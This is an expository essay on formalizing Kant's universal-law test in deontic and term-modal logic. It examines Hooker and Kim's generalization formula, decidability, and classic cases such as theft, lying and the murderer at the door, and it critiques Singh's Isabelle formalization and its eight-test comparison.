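Anna has met her obligations in worlds 1 and 2, so whatever holds in both is obligatory for her. The same goes for Ben in worlds 1 and 3. Anna pays in both of her worlds and Ben in both of his, so ∀x O_x(Pays(x)) is true, meaning that everyone ought to pay. But O_anna(∀y Pays(y)) is false because Ben doesn't pay in world 2, so Anna has no obligation to make sure that everyone pays. If we count a world as acceptable overall only when both have met their obligations, then only world 1 is acceptable, and it ought to be that everyone pays. However, we can't tell from that statement that Ben is the one at fault in world 2.

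John Horty's example of a gambler is a good reason not to write "Anna ought to pay" as "it ought to be that Anna pays". Jane can keep her $5, or gamble it and either win another $5 or lose what she has. If more money is better, she gambles and wins in the best worlds. So it ought to be that Jane gambles, according to the semantics of ideal worlds, but nothing in the story suggests that she ought to gamble.

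Frijters, Meheus and Van De Putte (2021), in *Reasoning with Rules and Rights*, argue that adding quantifiers to standard deontic logic is not enough to capture general rules, such as the rule that all drivers must yield to traffic from their right. Many logics attach obligations to agents. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) has an operator for "it ought to be the case for agent i that", and *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) combines an agent with a dyadic operator, as in "agent i ought to do A, given B". However, the first paper's language has a fixed, finite list of agents and no quantifiers, so we can write out Anna's and Ben's obligations one by one, but not those of every driver.

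### Operators with a variable in the index

Hooker and Kim's formula ∀x(C(x) ⇒_x A(x)) has a quantified variable in the arrow's index. Melvin Fitting, Lars Thalmann and Andrei Voronkov designed *term-modal logic* for operators of this kind. They introduced it for knowledge and belief, where ∀x □_x Hero(x) can mean that everyone believes they are the hero of their own story.

Its semantics needs one change. A model relates a world and a person, rather than a world alone, to further worlds. On the deontic reading, these are the worlds where the person has fulfilled every obligation they have in the first world, as in the rent example. Because the index may be a variable, the language can express that every parent of a sick child has an obligation to care for that child. A second index can name the person to whom the obligation is owed, here the child.

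In *An Andersonian-Kangerian Reduction of Term-Modal Deontic Logics*, Frijters (2023) reduced a family of these logics to modal logics without indexed operators. Let Q(a) mean "a is a good person", or "a has fulfilled all of a's obligations". The reduction translates O_a(S) as □(Q(a) → S), with an ordinary box. Frijters proved that a formula is a theorem of the term-modal logic exactly when its translation is a theorem of the corresponding modal logic. The translation is the Anderson–Kanger definition with a separate d for each person. It is also closer to Leibniz, who in the seventeenth century analysed obligation as what is necessary for a good person to do.

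The simple translation does not seem to work for logics in which □_a S implies S, as when □_a means "a knows that". For one such logic, Frijters, in *An Andersonian-Kangerian Reduction of Term-Modal S5*, had to use devices from hybrid logic for naming worlds. Hooker and Kim's □_a should cause less trouble, because reason may require a false belief when good evidence is misleading, so □_a S need not imply S.

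Term-modal logic can supply a semantics for □_a and ◇_a, but the arrow is harder. We can't read C(x) ⇒_x A(x) as a box applied to an ordinary if-then. That would mean that in every world where x acts as x has decided to, x does A if C holds. But then in all those worlds x also does A if C holds and it is Tuesday, so the watch thief would have a second plan of stealing on Tuesdays, which maximality rules out. Any box in front of an ordinary if-then has this problem, because adding a condition to a true if-then never makes it false.

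It is easier to take each agent's plans as given and list them. Deontic logicians use a similar device, *neighbourhood semantics*, in which each world comes with a list of the propositions that are obligatory there. Because the list is taken as given, it can include a proposition without including its logical consequences.

### The missing semantics

Kim and colleagues state only one law for their operators, the equivalence of ◇_a S and ¬□_a ¬S, and in the journal version they call a deductive system and a formal semantics "unnecessary for our project". For explaining the principles that is probably right. But a proof needs either rules that determine what follows from what, or a definition of when a formula is true, and with only this one law very little is provable. These statements, for example, are not:

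- If a can rationally believe S and T together, then a can rationally believe S.
- Reason never requires a to believe both S and ¬S.
- If a plan fails the generalization test for one agent, it fails for every agent with the same reasons.

A small semantics would be enough to settle them. For the generalization test, a model needs only these parts:

- a set of worlds, and a set of agents that is the same in every world, with a record of which predicates are true of whom in each world;
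- for each world w and agent a, a non-empty set B(w, a) of worlds that a, reasoning well from the evidence at w, cannot rule out;
- for each world v, a set N(v) of worlds that are physically possible given how things are in v, including how people react;
- for each world and agent, a list of the agent's action plans there, each a pair of reasons and an act.

We also have to require that agents carry out their plans. If x has the plan C(x) ⇒_x A(x) in some world and C(x) is true there, then A(x) must be true there too. Otherwise the liar would pass the test, because there would be a world where everyone has the liar's plan but hardly anyone lies.

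The generalization formula is then true at w if there is a world v in B(w, a), and a world u in N(v), such that in u everyone has the plan, C(a) is true and A(a) is true. The last condition is redundant, because if everyone has the plan, so does a, and if C(a) is also true, the requirement that agents carry out their plans makes A(a) true.

The first two statements in the list above now have proofs. Any world where S and T are both true is a world where S is true, and since B(w, a) is never empty, S and ¬S cannot both hold throughout it. The third is false in general, because two agents with the same reasons may have different evidence. For example, a newcomer who doesn't know how people in a town react to lies may be unable to rule out worlds that a native can. This is a problem for Hooker and Kim, who derive the test from the premise that reasons justify the same act for everyone. They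 could avoid it by counting the evidence among the reasons, or by requiring B(w, a) to be the same for all agents.

For the liar, three kinds of world matter. In u₁ only the liar has the plan, and lies work. In u₂ everyone has the plan, listeners have stopped believing anyone, and the liar can no longer deceive. In u₃ everyone has the plan and listeners believe the lies anyway. The formula is true if a world like u₃ is physically possible in at least one world that the liar cannot rule out. Otherwise it is false and the lie is unethical. Treating u₃ as possible but very unlikely would require degrees of belief, which this model lacks. Whether to include u₃ at all depends on how listeners behave, which the semantics does not settle.

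### What a machine could decide

A logic is *decidable* if a mechanical procedure can always determine, in a finite number of steps, whether a given formula is a theorem. Standard deontic logic without quantifiers is decidable. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) gives such procedures for logics with a separate obligation operator for each of a fixed list of agents. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) encodes deontic formulas as answer set programs, so that a computer can check whether the formulas are satisfiable, meaning they could all be true together.

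Quantifiers can make a logic undecidable. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it is valid. First-order logic is decidable if every predicate has just one place, as in Late(x), but Saul Kripke showed in 1962 that adding a box can make even this part undecidable. Frank Wolter and Michael Zakharyaschev later identified large decidable parts of first-order modal logic. The main restriction is that a modal operator may apply only to formulas with at most one free variable, meaning a variable that no quantifier inside the formula governs. The part without modal operators must also be simple enough, for instance by having only one-place predicates.

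The generalization formula meets both restrictions if we treat "x has this plan" as a one-place predicate, as the list of plans allows. Its modal operators, ◇_a and P, then apply to a formula about everyone and the named agent a, which has no free variables. The quantified index on the arrow becomes part of the predicate. Formulas such as ∀x O_x(S) can't be handled this way, because they quantify over the index of a real modal operator, and logics that allow this are undecidable in general. The utility test is even harder in theory, because it quantifies over all alternative acts, and full second-order logic has no complete set of axioms. In practice a machine has a finite set of acts, so it can check "for every alternative" by comparing the plan with each one.

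Researchers can give up decidability to gain expressive power. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) embeds deontic logics in higher-order logic, where a theorem prover may find a proof or may run forever without an answer.

Even with a decision procedure, we could rarely determine whether a plan passes the test. The liar's test proposition is neither a theorem nor a contradiction, so logic alone doesn't settle it. We could add premises about how listeners behave, but the premise we need is that lies could not possibly still work if everyone told them. Anyone who has established that has already done most of the test.

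More usefully, a program can check whether the formula is true in a finite model. It can always do this, even if the logic is undecidable, because it only has to look through the worlds. If there are 100 worlds the liar can't rule out, 100 physically possible worlds for each of these, and 1,000 agents, finding the worlds where everyone has the plan takes at most ten million look-ups, which a computer can do in well under a second. But someone has to build the model first, and leaving out u₃ is enough to make the program classify the lie as unethical.

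## Testing whether everyone could act on the same plan

In *Doing Ethics with Our Brains*, Hooker derives the generalization test in plain words from the premises that people act for reasons and that reason is universal. His example is a student who cheats in an exam.

1. The student has three reasons: cheating is safe, a good job would be welcome, and a good grade will help to get one.
2. Reasons justify the same act for everyone who has them, so the student must accept that these reasons justify cheating for every other student they apply to.
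3. If all those students cheated, either the school would crack down or cheating would become so common that grades meant nothing.
4. If the school cracked down, cheating would no longer be safe. If grades meant nothing, a good one would no longer help anyone to get a job.

Whichever happens, one of the student's own reasons is gone. The student treats the reasons as good enough for everyone while relying on most people not to act on them. To pass the generalization test, an agent must be able to rationally believe that the reasons for an act are consistent with everyone who has those reasons doing the same. This is what the generalization formula expresses:

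◇_a P( ∀x(C(x) ⇒_x A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

The quantified part states the policy that everyone has the plan. C(a) adds that the agent's own reasons still hold under that policy, and A(a) adds that the agent still does the act.

Without C(a), hardly any plan would fail the test. Consider a town where stealing is never safe because everyone is ready to steal whenever it is. Everyone there has the thief's plan and nobody steals, so the quantified part is true on its own. C(a) excludes this town because the thief's reasons include being able to steal safely.

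A(a) matters when the agent still has the reasons for the act but can no longer perform it. *Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (Korsgaard 1985) describes a reading of Kant's best-known example, the false promise to repay a loan, that fits this case. If everyone who needed money made such promises, lenders would stop accepting them, and a promise of this sort has to be accepted to be made. The borrower would still need money but could no longer make the promise. If saying the words is enough to make a promise, the borrower could still make it, and the verdict again depends on what C includes.

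### The stolen watch

For the theft from the open display case, let:

- Wants(a): a would like to have an item on display in a shop.
- Safe(a): a can get away with stealing it.
- Steals(a): a steals it.

The plan is Wants(a) ∧ Safe(a) ⇒_a Steals(a), and putting it into the formula gives the test proposition:

◇_a P( ∀x(Wants(x) ∧ Safe(x) ⇒_x Steals(x)) ∧ Wants(a) ∧ Safe(a) ∧ Steals(a) )

Hooker and Kim point out that many customers would like a new watch and could get away with stealing one. If they all stole one, the shop would put the watches under glass and install a security system. Safe(a) would then be false, so the thief cannot rationally believe that the whole combination is possible.

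| Step | Ethics or fact? |
|---|---|
| The thief would steal whenever both reasons hold. | Fact, about the thief's reasoning |
| A plan is ethical only if its test proposition is true. | Ethics |
| The formula above is the test proposition for this plan. | Neither (substitution) |
| Shops would protect their goods if everyone stole when it was safe. | Fact, about shops |
| The thief cannot rationally believe that stealing would still be safe, so the test proposition is false. | Fact, according to Kim and colleagues, though it also takes a judgment about what is rational to believe |
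| The plan is unethical. | Logic, from the steps above |

The only ethical premise is the general one in the second row, which would be the same for any other plan. The test does not require assuming that stealing is wrong or that it harms the shop.

### Lies for convenience and lies for protection

The lie told for convenience fails in the same way as the theft, except that listeners react instead of shops. Lying for other reasons isn't necessarily unethical. Hooker considers the people who hid Anne Frank's family in Amsterdam and, as he tells it, lied to the police about where the family was. Their reason was that the lie would help to conceal the family. If everyone with that reason lied, the police would probably believe none of them, but they still wouldn't know where to look. The lie would still help to conceal the family, so the plan passes.

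The act is the same in both cases and only C differs. But the verdict depends on the helpers' exact reason for lying. If everyone lied, the police would expect it and may well search the building. So if the helpers lied because it would make the police go away, universal lying removes their reason and the plan fails. Hooker's conclusion holds only if their actual reason was the vaguer one, "this will help to conceal them". That conclusion is at least easier to accept than Kant's. Korsgaard lists Kant's debate with Benjamin Constant, about lying to a murderer whose victim is hiding in your house, among the infamous cases in which Kant seems to forbid us to prevent other people's wrongs.

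### What changes in the imagined world

Kim and colleagues explain the quantified part of the formula in two ways. In general they take it to mean that everyone *has* the plan, but in the watch example they take it to mean that everyone *steals* when the conditions apply. The test needs the second reading, for the same reason that the liar's plan has to be one that people carry out. In the journal version they write, more loosely still, that everyone to whom the reasons apply "could engage in the same actions". This is too weak for the watch example, because shops don't install alarms merely because customers could steal.

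If everyone acts on the plan, then everyone who wants something and can take it safely steals it, but other people don't. The number of people who meet those conditions must stay roughly as it is in the real world. Otherwise the thief could imagine a world where everyone has the plan but nobody else likes watches, so the shop never notices.

Shops also need time to react. On the first morning after everyone adopts the plan, the watches are still in the open case and the thief can still take one, so Hooker and Kim must mean a later time, when shops have responded to the losses.

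The test allows for any change that universal adoption of the plan would cause, whether or not an authority intervenes. Suppose a designer programs an ambulance to use its siren whenever that would help it arrive sooner, even when there is no emergency. If all ambulances did this, other drivers would learn to ignore sirens, and using the siren would no longer save time. Kim and colleagues reject the plan for this reason. If drivers kept pulling over however often they heard a siren, the same plan would pass the test.

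The strength of P is harder to settle. On the strict reading, which allows nearly every plan, the theft passes because one shop assistant might forget to lock one case. Kim and colleagues read P about this strictly elsewhere, when they discuss a driver who brakes hard for a pedestrian with another car close behind. They accept that braking is consistent with avoiding a collision, "even if this is improbable", and by that standard an unlocked case is possible too.

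What they say in words about the theft is stronger than the formula. According to Hooker and Kim, rationality constrains the thief to believe that if everyone adopted the plan, the thief's second reason would no longer apply. This is a claim about what *would* happen, and the formula is only about what *could*. Philosophers write S □→ T for "if S were true, T would be true" (the box is part of the arrow here, and has nothing to do with □_a). A formula closer to Hooker and Kim's explanation would be:

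◇_a( ∀x(C(x) ⇒_x A(x)) □→ (C(a) ∧ A(a)) )

One forgetful shop assistant is no longer enough for the thief's plan to pass the test, because the thief has no good reason to expect one. The disadvantage is that somebody has to judge what would happen in a world quite unlike ours, with no clear rule for how much of our world to keep the same. But Hooker and Kim's examples already depend on that judgment.

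### The charge of emptiness

Critics of Kant have long complained that a test like this has no content of its own. Freyenhagen (2011), in *Empty, Useless, and Dangerous?*, describes this "empty formalism" objection as the charge that Kant's ethics is merely formal and so fails to give specific guidance. Many credit Hegel with the sharpest version. According to Freyenhagen, neither side of the dispute has been able to defeat the other decisively.

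In an essay of 1803, Hegel gives the example of someone who has accepted a deposit for safekeeping and thinks about not returning it. If everyone kept other people's deposits, there would soon be no deposits, but Hegel sees no contradiction in a world without them. He thinks Kant found one only by assuming that property should exist, which itself needs an argument.

Korsgaard replies that the contradiction is between a world without deposits and an agent who uses one. This reply also applies to the formula, since C(a) includes "someone has left a deposit with a", which the universal policy would make false. We don't have to assume that deposits are good, because the agent's own plan relies on them.

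John Stuart Mill had a different complaint, which Korsgaard also quotes. He thought Kant had failed to show "any logical (not to say physical) impossibility" in everyone's adopting immoral rules, and had shown only that nobody would choose the consequences. Using the operator P requires the kind of claim that Mill thought Kant couldn't support. For the theft, Hooker and Kim have a partial answer. They argue that locked display cases would take away the thief's reason for stealing, not that they would be unpleasant. But the cases would be locked because of how shopkeepers behave, and Mill would surely have said that this is not physical impossibility.

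McDonald charges Hooker, Kim and Donaldson's generalization test with emptiness. Kant seems to have needed extra principles to get his results. His argument against suicide, for instance, relies on the claim that the purpose of self-love is to further life. The three researchers supply no such principles, so McDonald doubts that their test rules out enough. The deposit example doesn't settle this, because keeping a deposit depends on other people's trust. Plans that don't depend on anyone's cooperation are much more likely to pass the test.

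### Refusing to help

Kant held that a maxim can fail in two ways. It may be inconceivable as a universal law, which Kantians call a *contradiction in conception*. Or it may be conceivable as a universal law but impossible to will as one without contradiction, which they call a *contradiction in the will*. McDonald uses Onora O'Neill's terms for these, conceptual and volitional inconsistency.

Someone might plan to ignore people in need whenever helping would be a nuisance. If everyone had this plan, there would still be people in need, probably more than now, and helping them would still be a nuisance, so the agent could go on ignoring them. The plan therefore passes the test. McDonald objects that Hooker, Kim and Donaldson test only for conceptual inconsistency. Kant granted that a world of such people is possible, but he thought we could not rationally will to live in it.

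McDonald is right about the formula. But each test is only a necessary condition, so Kim and colleagues can rely on the utility test to reject this plan, since helping usually does more good than refusing. However, this changes the duty. Kant requires us to help others sometimes and to some extent, which leaves us some latitude. The utility test removes that latitude by rejecting any plan that does less good than an available ethical alternative. McDonald also finds this test too demanding.

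The alternative is to add the missing test. *Is the Categorical Imperative Self-Refuting?* states it as a question: that work has us look for intentions that we are bound to have simply as human agents, but could not carry out if our maxim were universal. Hooker and Kim could accommodate this with one more conjunct. Let Able(a) mean that a has whatever a needs in order to act at all:

◇_a P( ∀x(C(x) ⇒_x A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ Able(a) )

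We have to say what Able(a) includes. Korsgaard suggests that an agent necessarily wants to be effective in pursuing ends and free to adopt new ones, but she leaves the details for later. She also warns against building morality into the definition. If we define a rational agent as someone who opposes bad consequences, the test assumes the connection between reason and morality that Kant was trying to prove.

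Olson makes do with very little: to will anything, an agent must be alive. In Olson's example Karli decides never to help others so that she has time for leisure. The proof needs two facts, that everyone wants leisure and that nobody stays alive without help from someone else. It then goes like this:

1. If Karli's maxim were a universal law, everyone who wanted leisure would help nobody.
2. Everyone wants leisure, so nobody would help Karli.
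3. Without help, Karli would not be alive.
4. But Karli cannot will anything, including her own leisure, unless she is alive.

So Karli wills a world in which she is both alive and not alive. The argument depends mostly on the second fact. Olson defends it by saying we need people to feed us as infants and doctors when we are sick, but concedes that we need such help only at some times. The logic cannot represent times. A healthy adult whose parents have already raised her could will that everyone stop helping tomorrow, and might live for years.

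Olson also derives an obligation to help someone. But obligations in this logic attach to an act together with its purpose, so Olson proves only that Karli must help someone *in order to have leisure*, which is hardly the duty Kant had in mind. *Why positive duties cannot be derived from Kant's Formula of Universal Law* argues that the problem is general, because universalizing may show that we must not do something or must not adopt a maxim, but never that we must do something. On this view, Karli may not adopt a policy of never helping, but nothing follows about what she must do instead.

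### Violence

Some violent plans pass the test. Korsgaard takes an example from Paul Dietrichson, in which a woman considers the maxim of killing any baby of hers that weighs less than six pounds. Every mother could conceivably do this. Korsgaard objects that the maxim leaves out the mother's reason, so she revises it to killing babies who cry at night more than average, in order to get enough sleep. The revised maxim also passes, because however many parents acted on it, a tired parent with a crying baby could still do the same.

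Korsgaard explains the difference from promising by distinguishing *conventional* actions from *natural* ones. Promising exists only because people generally follow certain rules, and it would disappear if everyone broke them. Killing depends only on the laws of nature, so it would remain possible no matter how many people did it. Pomona College's *Discussion of Kant's Cases* (2023), a set of course notes on Henry Allison's commentary on Kant, gives the more everyday example of attacking a person out of anger. Allison considers three solutions to the problem and finds none satisfactory.

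Dietrichson's own solution was to treat the killing as a contradiction in the will. Korsgaard replies that this yields the wrong kind of duty. In the *Groundwork* Kant connects this kind of contradiction with duties that leave us some latitude, like the duty to help. The duty not to kill a child leaves a parent no latitude, and the law can rightfully enforce it, unlike duties of virtue.

Some violent plans do fail the test, because they work only if others hold back. Korsgaard stresses that someone who murders a rival for a job would be the next victim if everyone did that. But this argument doesn't rule out killing from hatred or for revenge, because the killer wants only the victim's death and can have it no matter how many other people kill. Korsgaard admits that a contradiction is hard to find here, and says that Kant's other formula, about treating people as ends, handles such cases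 easily.

Hooker and Kim use the autonomy test to rule out violence, since murder and serious injury obviously interfere with the victim's plans. This is reasonable because the tests are necessary conditions, so failing any one of them makes an action unethical. But the generalization test then contributes nothing to the case against some of the worst things people do, so the autonomy test must be sound without its support.

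### Harmless plans that seem to fail

It is worse for the method if a harmless plan fails this test than if a wrong plan passes it. A wrong plan that passes may still fail another test, but failing one test is enough to make a plan unethical, and no other test can reverse that.

The Pomona College notes include two examples from Allison's commentary. One person plays tennis at ten on Sunday mornings because the courts are not crowded then. If everyone who wanted to play came at that time, the courts would be full and the player would no longer have that reason. Another person buys clockwork trains but never sells them. If everyone did the same, there would be none to buy. Both plans seem to fail the test, although they are obviously innocent.

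Allison replies that these are not genuine maxims, because a maxim is a general policy. The notes leave open whether people always have such policies, and mention a student's observation that we often tell ourselves "just this once" when we misbehave. But Allison is probably right about many tennis players, and maximality, the requirement to state the agent's reasons as generally as they really are, also calls for a general policy here. The real plan may be to play whenever the courts are quiet. If everyone did that, players would spread out over the week, and with enough courts each could still find a quiet hour. Changing the thief's plan to stealing from "whichever shop is unguarded" doesn't help it pass the test, because shopkeepers everywhere would respond by guarding their goods, whereas tennis clubs don't respond to players by closing the courts.

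The train buyer avoids the problem differently, because the policy covers only people to whom the reasons apply. If the buyer's reason is a love of clockwork trains, shopkeepers who don't care for them can go on selling. This works for new trains but not for antique ones, which would disappear from the market if every collector bought and none sold. Likewise, some tennis players come on Sunday because they love a deserted club. If enough people share that taste, the plan fails, and we can't substitute a more convenient description because it would be false.

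McCarty, in *False Negatives of the Categorical Imperative*, discusses harmless maxims of this sort, such as withdrawing all one's savings on a particular day, and proposes repairing some of them by adding conditional clauses. The saver's maxim could become to withdraw everything *if the bank can pay*. Everyone could have that policy, since anyone the bank couldn't pay would not act on it. McCarty argues that such repairs don't allow wrong maxims to pass the test.

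With Hooker and Kim's formula, however, the result depends on where the clause goes. If "the bank can pay" is part of C, the plan still fails, because C(a) requires the clause to be true in the imagined world, and a bank whose customers all wanted their money on the same day could not pay. If the clause is part of the act, so that the saver "asks for the money and takes it if the bank can pay", the plan passes. But then so does the plan of a thief whose only reason is wanting a watch and whose act is "steals one if it is safe". Where every case is locked, this thief still wants a watch and still carries out the act, by leaving the watches alone. Hooker and Kim would need a rule for which conditions belong in C and which in A, and maximality doesn't provide one, since it only compares plans for the same act.

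The same difficulty comes up with giving to the poor. F. H. Bradley objected to Kant that "succor the poor" presupposes poverty and also abolishes it. Let C(a) be "a knows someone poor whom a could help". If everyone helped, there might be nobody poor left. C(a) would then be false, and charity would be unethical. The plan passes if universal giving would not end poverty, but it would be very strange if whether giving is ethical depended on that.

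Korsgaard answers on Kant's behalf that people can hold a policy of helping those in need even where nobody is in need, although the policy then gives them nothing to do. Hooker and Kim can't use this answer because their formula requires the agent still to have the reason and still to act. They can't drop that requirement either, since would-be thieves in a town where every display case is locked also have a policy that gives them nothing to do. The giver wanted poverty to end, whereas the thief still wants a watch and can't get one. C(a) is false in both examples, so the formula can't distinguish them unless the plan also includes what the agent is trying to achieve.

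## Testing whether the plan would still achieve its purpose

Korsgaard reads Kant's universal law as asking whether an act would still serve the agent's purpose if it were everyone's standard way of pursuing that purpose. If it wouldn't, the agent's will contains what she calls a *practical contradiction*. Stealing a watch fails this test if universal theft would lead shops to lock every display case, because the thief couldn't get the watch. Giving to the poor passes even if universal giving would end poverty, because the givers would have achieved their purpose.

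The contradiction comes from Kant's view that whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means. On Korsgaard's account, willing an end differs from wishing for it because we think of ourselves as the cause that will bring it about. A borrower who makes a false promise relies on the promise to get money. By willing that everyone in need of money do the same, the borrower also wills a world where such promises get no money. This answers Mill's complaint that Kant never found an impossibility, because the conflict is between two things the borrower wills, even though a world without loans is coherent.

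Hooker and Kim could express the idea by adding a purpose, G(a), in place of C(a) and A(a):

◇_a P( ∀x(C(x) ⇒_x A(x)) ∧ G(a) )

The giver now passes, because the poor can have relief even if nobody needs to give. The thief fails only if G(a) is "a gets a watch without paying". If G(a) were just "a gets a watch", the thief would pass, because a thief who finds every case locked can still buy one. The tennis player who comes on Sunday for a quiet court still fails, because the court wouldn't be quiet if everyone came then.

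### The parent and the crying child

Korsgaard's reading is meant to catch acts that remain possible however many people do them. Every parent who wants to sleep could kill a child that cries at night, so a practical contradiction has to come from the parent's purpose. Singh finds one by arguing that a mother who wants to sleep must also will to be alive. If all mothers killed loud children, her own mother might have killed her as an infant, so she could not be secure in her life.

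Korsgaard herself made the argument from security about killing a rival for a job. Wanting a job includes wanting to keep it, and the killer could not keep it if murder were the usual way to get one. She took the idea from Mill, who thought no good was worth much if anyone stronger could take it away the next moment. She also insisted that staying alive is a condition of having the job, not a further desire. Otherwise the verdict would depend on what else the killer happened to want.

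The argument is much weaker for the parent. Someone who has killed for a job still has rivals, but a mother is no longer a baby, so a policy of killing babies that cry doesn't threaten her. She may even know that she was a quiet baby, whom the policy would have spared. Like someone who kills for revenge, she also wants an immediate result, so security matters less to her purpose. Korsgaard concedes that her reading doesn't rule out suicide either, because suicide would still end a person's misery however many people chose it. Kleingeld (2018), in *A Contradiction of the Right Kind*, considers the argument a partial solution and doubts that murderers always want secure possession of anything.

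The reading works best for cases where people make an exception of themselves, such as cheating, which succeeds only because most people don't do it. Korsgaard thinks this is the kind of wrongdoing that tempts most of us.

### Singh's definitions

In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018), Bentzen and Lindner still called formalizing Kant's universal law an open problem, because Powers hadn't worked out the details. *Deontological Machine Ethics* warned that a simple consistency test might forbid only obviously contradictory maxims. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) lists at least one attempt, an answer set program for Kant's imperative and for Constant's objection about lying.

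Singh formalized Korsgaard's reading in about 100 lines of code on top of an existing dyadic deontic logic, in which obligations are relative to a context. The system has six definitions:

1. A *maxim* is a triple (C, A, G), meaning "in circumstances C, do A for goal G".
2. Agent s *wills* the maxim if C → A(s) holds at every world. Whenever the circumstances hold, s does the act.
3. The maxim is *effective* for s if, at every world, s wills it exactly when G is true.
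4. The maxim is *not universalizable* if, whenever everyone wills it, it is not effective.
5. The *Formula of Universal Law*, which Singh adds as an axiom: if a maxim is well-formed and not universalizable, it is prohibited.
6. A maxim is *well-formed* if its circumstances contain neither the act nor the goal. In symbols, ¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → A(s)) holds at every world.

The second definition describes what people do, not why they do it, so someone who always runs out of habit when they are late counts as willing the maxim of running. C also has no variable for an agent, unlike C(x) in Hooker and Kim's formula. If C is "I am short of money" and everyone wills the maxim, everyone makes false promises whenever *I* am short of money.

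The third definition is stricter than it seems, because it requires the action to be necessary for the purpose. Suppose Ben studies in order to pass an exam. If there is a world where he passes without studying, his maxim isn't effective, even though studying is an excellent way to pass.

Singh added the sixth definition after discovering that the axiom made the logic inconsistent without it. The example of a badly formed maxim is "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast." A contradiction can arise like this:

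1. C → A(s) is now "if I eat breakfast, I eat breakfast", which is true at every world. So I will the maxim everywhere.
2. At some world I skip breakfast, so the goal is false there although I will the maxim. The maxim isn't effective, whether or not everyone wills it.
3. The axiom therefore prohibits it. In the context of my eating breakfast, I ought not to eat breakfast.
4. The logic allows no obligation that is impossible to meet in its own context.

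Singh concludes from this that such a maxim is the wrong kind of principle to evaluate because it can't guide anyone's action.

### Lies and jokes

Singh defines a lie as a maxim whose act is to state a known falsehood and whose goal requires somebody to believe it. The argument that lying is prohibited should go as follows:

1. Suppose everyone wills the liar's maxim. The circumstances hold, so everyone states the falsehood.
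2. If everyone states a falsehood, nobody believes it.
3. The goal requires somebody to believe it, so the liar doesn't achieve the goal.
4. The liar wills the maxim and the goal is false, so the maxim isn't effective.
5. The maxim is therefore not universalizable, and the axiom prohibits it.

The second step is the factual premise, which Singh calls the convention of trust. The other steps follow from definitions or from the assumption that the circumstances hold. A joke differs at the third step because its goal is to amuse. People can laugh at a story without believing it, so the trust premise doesn't prevent the joke from achieving its goal. Singh takes this distinction from Korsgaard and reports a proof that joking is permissible.

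This is a good argument about lying, but the printed proof doesn't use it. Isabelle, the proof assistant in which Singh wrote the system, lists the premises behind each step. For lying, these are the maxim's form, its well-formedness, and the assumption that the circumstances hold. They don't include the definition of a lie or the trust premise.

The sixth definition explains why they weren't needed. An if-then statement is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false. So if ¬(C → A(s)) holds at every world, then at every world C is true and s does not do A. Similarly, G is false at every world. Now take any well-formed maxim:

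1. The circumstances always hold and s never does the act, so s doesn't will the maxim.
2. It is therefore false that everyone wills it.
3. "If everyone wills it, it is not effective" is true, because its first part is false.
4. The maxim is therefore not universalizable, and the axiom prohibits it.

As printed, then, the system prohibits every well-formed maxim, whether it is about lying, joking or watering the plants. Singh surely meant only that the circumstances don't guarantee the act, so C → A(s) should be false at *some* world. If we make that change and judge willing separately at each world, the five-step argument about lying works and needs its trust premise.

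The joking proof also assumes a well-formed maxim, so the axiom prohibits the joke that the proof shows to be permissible. Both results can follow if the premises contradict each other, because contradictory premises prove anything. The premises do contradict each other if "the goal requires belief" is an ordinary if-then statement. G is false at every world, so the statement is true at every world, and no well-formed maxim can meet the definition of a joke. The premises listed for the joking proof fit this explanation, since they include the definition of a joke and well-formedness but not the axiom.

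### The murderer at the door

A murderer called Bill asks whether Sara is at home. She is, but you say she's out. If everyone lied to murderers, Bill would presumably expect a lie and search the house. Korsgaard answers that Bill can't announce his plan, so he has to assume you don't know he's a murderer. So even if everyone lies to murderers, he thinks you have no reason to lie to him. He believes you, and the lie protects Sara. This answer doesn't cover a murderer who is open about his plans. Korsgaard thinks you should refuse to answer him.

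Singh turns this into three factual premises:

- Protecting Sara requires Bill to believe that she isn't at home.
- If one person thinks that another is lying, the first doesn't believe the statement.
- If everyone wills a maxim, then people expect anyone who believes the circumstances hold to do the act.

Isabelle then reports that the lie is permissible, but the proof uses none of the three premises. It depends only on the murderer's maxim being well-formed and on his being at the door. Singh explains in a comment that the factual premises are "not strong enough to generate a prohibition". On this explanation, "permissible" means only that Isabelle derived no prohibition.

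Repairing the sixth definition wouldn't make the verdict stronger. The axiom has the form "if not universalizable, then prohibited", and the system has no way to derive "permissible" from "universalizable". Failing to derive a prohibition doesn't prove that there isn't one, since another premise might produce it. A machine given no facts about murderers or their victims would also fail to derive a prohibition. Singh's proof would be the same even if Bill didn't believe the lie, although Korsgaard's conclusion depends on his believing it.

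### The eight tests

Singh compared three systems. The first, a control, was the dyadic logic with nothing added. The second was a formalization that Moshe Kroy published in 1976 and Singh programmed for the comparison. Its main principle is that an act permissible for one person is permissible for everyone. This captures the universality of reason but leaves out what would happen if everyone did the act. Olson considers it closer to the Golden Rule than to Kant.

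| Test | Plain logic | Kroy | Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| The universal law adds something to the plain logic | no | yes | yes |
| An obligation for one person is an obligation for all | no | yes | yes |
| Obligations never contradict each other | no | no | yes |
| "Ought to do A and B" equals "ought to do A and ought to do B" | no | no | yes |
| Prohibits acts that not everyone could do | no | no | yes |
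| Evaluates maxims, not bare acts | no | no | yes |
| Can prohibit conventional acts, such as false promises | no | no | yes |
| Can prohibit natural acts, such as killing | no | no | yes |

The plain logic passed none of the eight tests, Kroy's formalization passed two, and Singh's passed all of them. Singh derived the tests from Kantian literature and moral intuition, and checked the new system against them while building it. The tests are useful as a specification because each makes a vague demand precise enough to check. But Singh built the system to pass them all, so its perfect score doesn't predict how it would do on tests someone else chose.

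The comparison was also uneven. The plain logic could not pass the first test, because a logic cannot add anything to itself. Neither rival represents maxims, so neither could pass the sixth. Singh proves that the property in the fourth test rules out contradictory obligations, so the third and fourth tests overlap.

The list has no test that checks whether a system permits an innocent maxim. A system does well on the fifth, seventh and eighth tests by prohibiting things, so one that prohibits every well-formed maxim does very well on them. If Singh had included a few harmless maxims, such as calling a friend to cheer her up, the tests might have revealed the fault in the sixth definition.

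### Olson's logic

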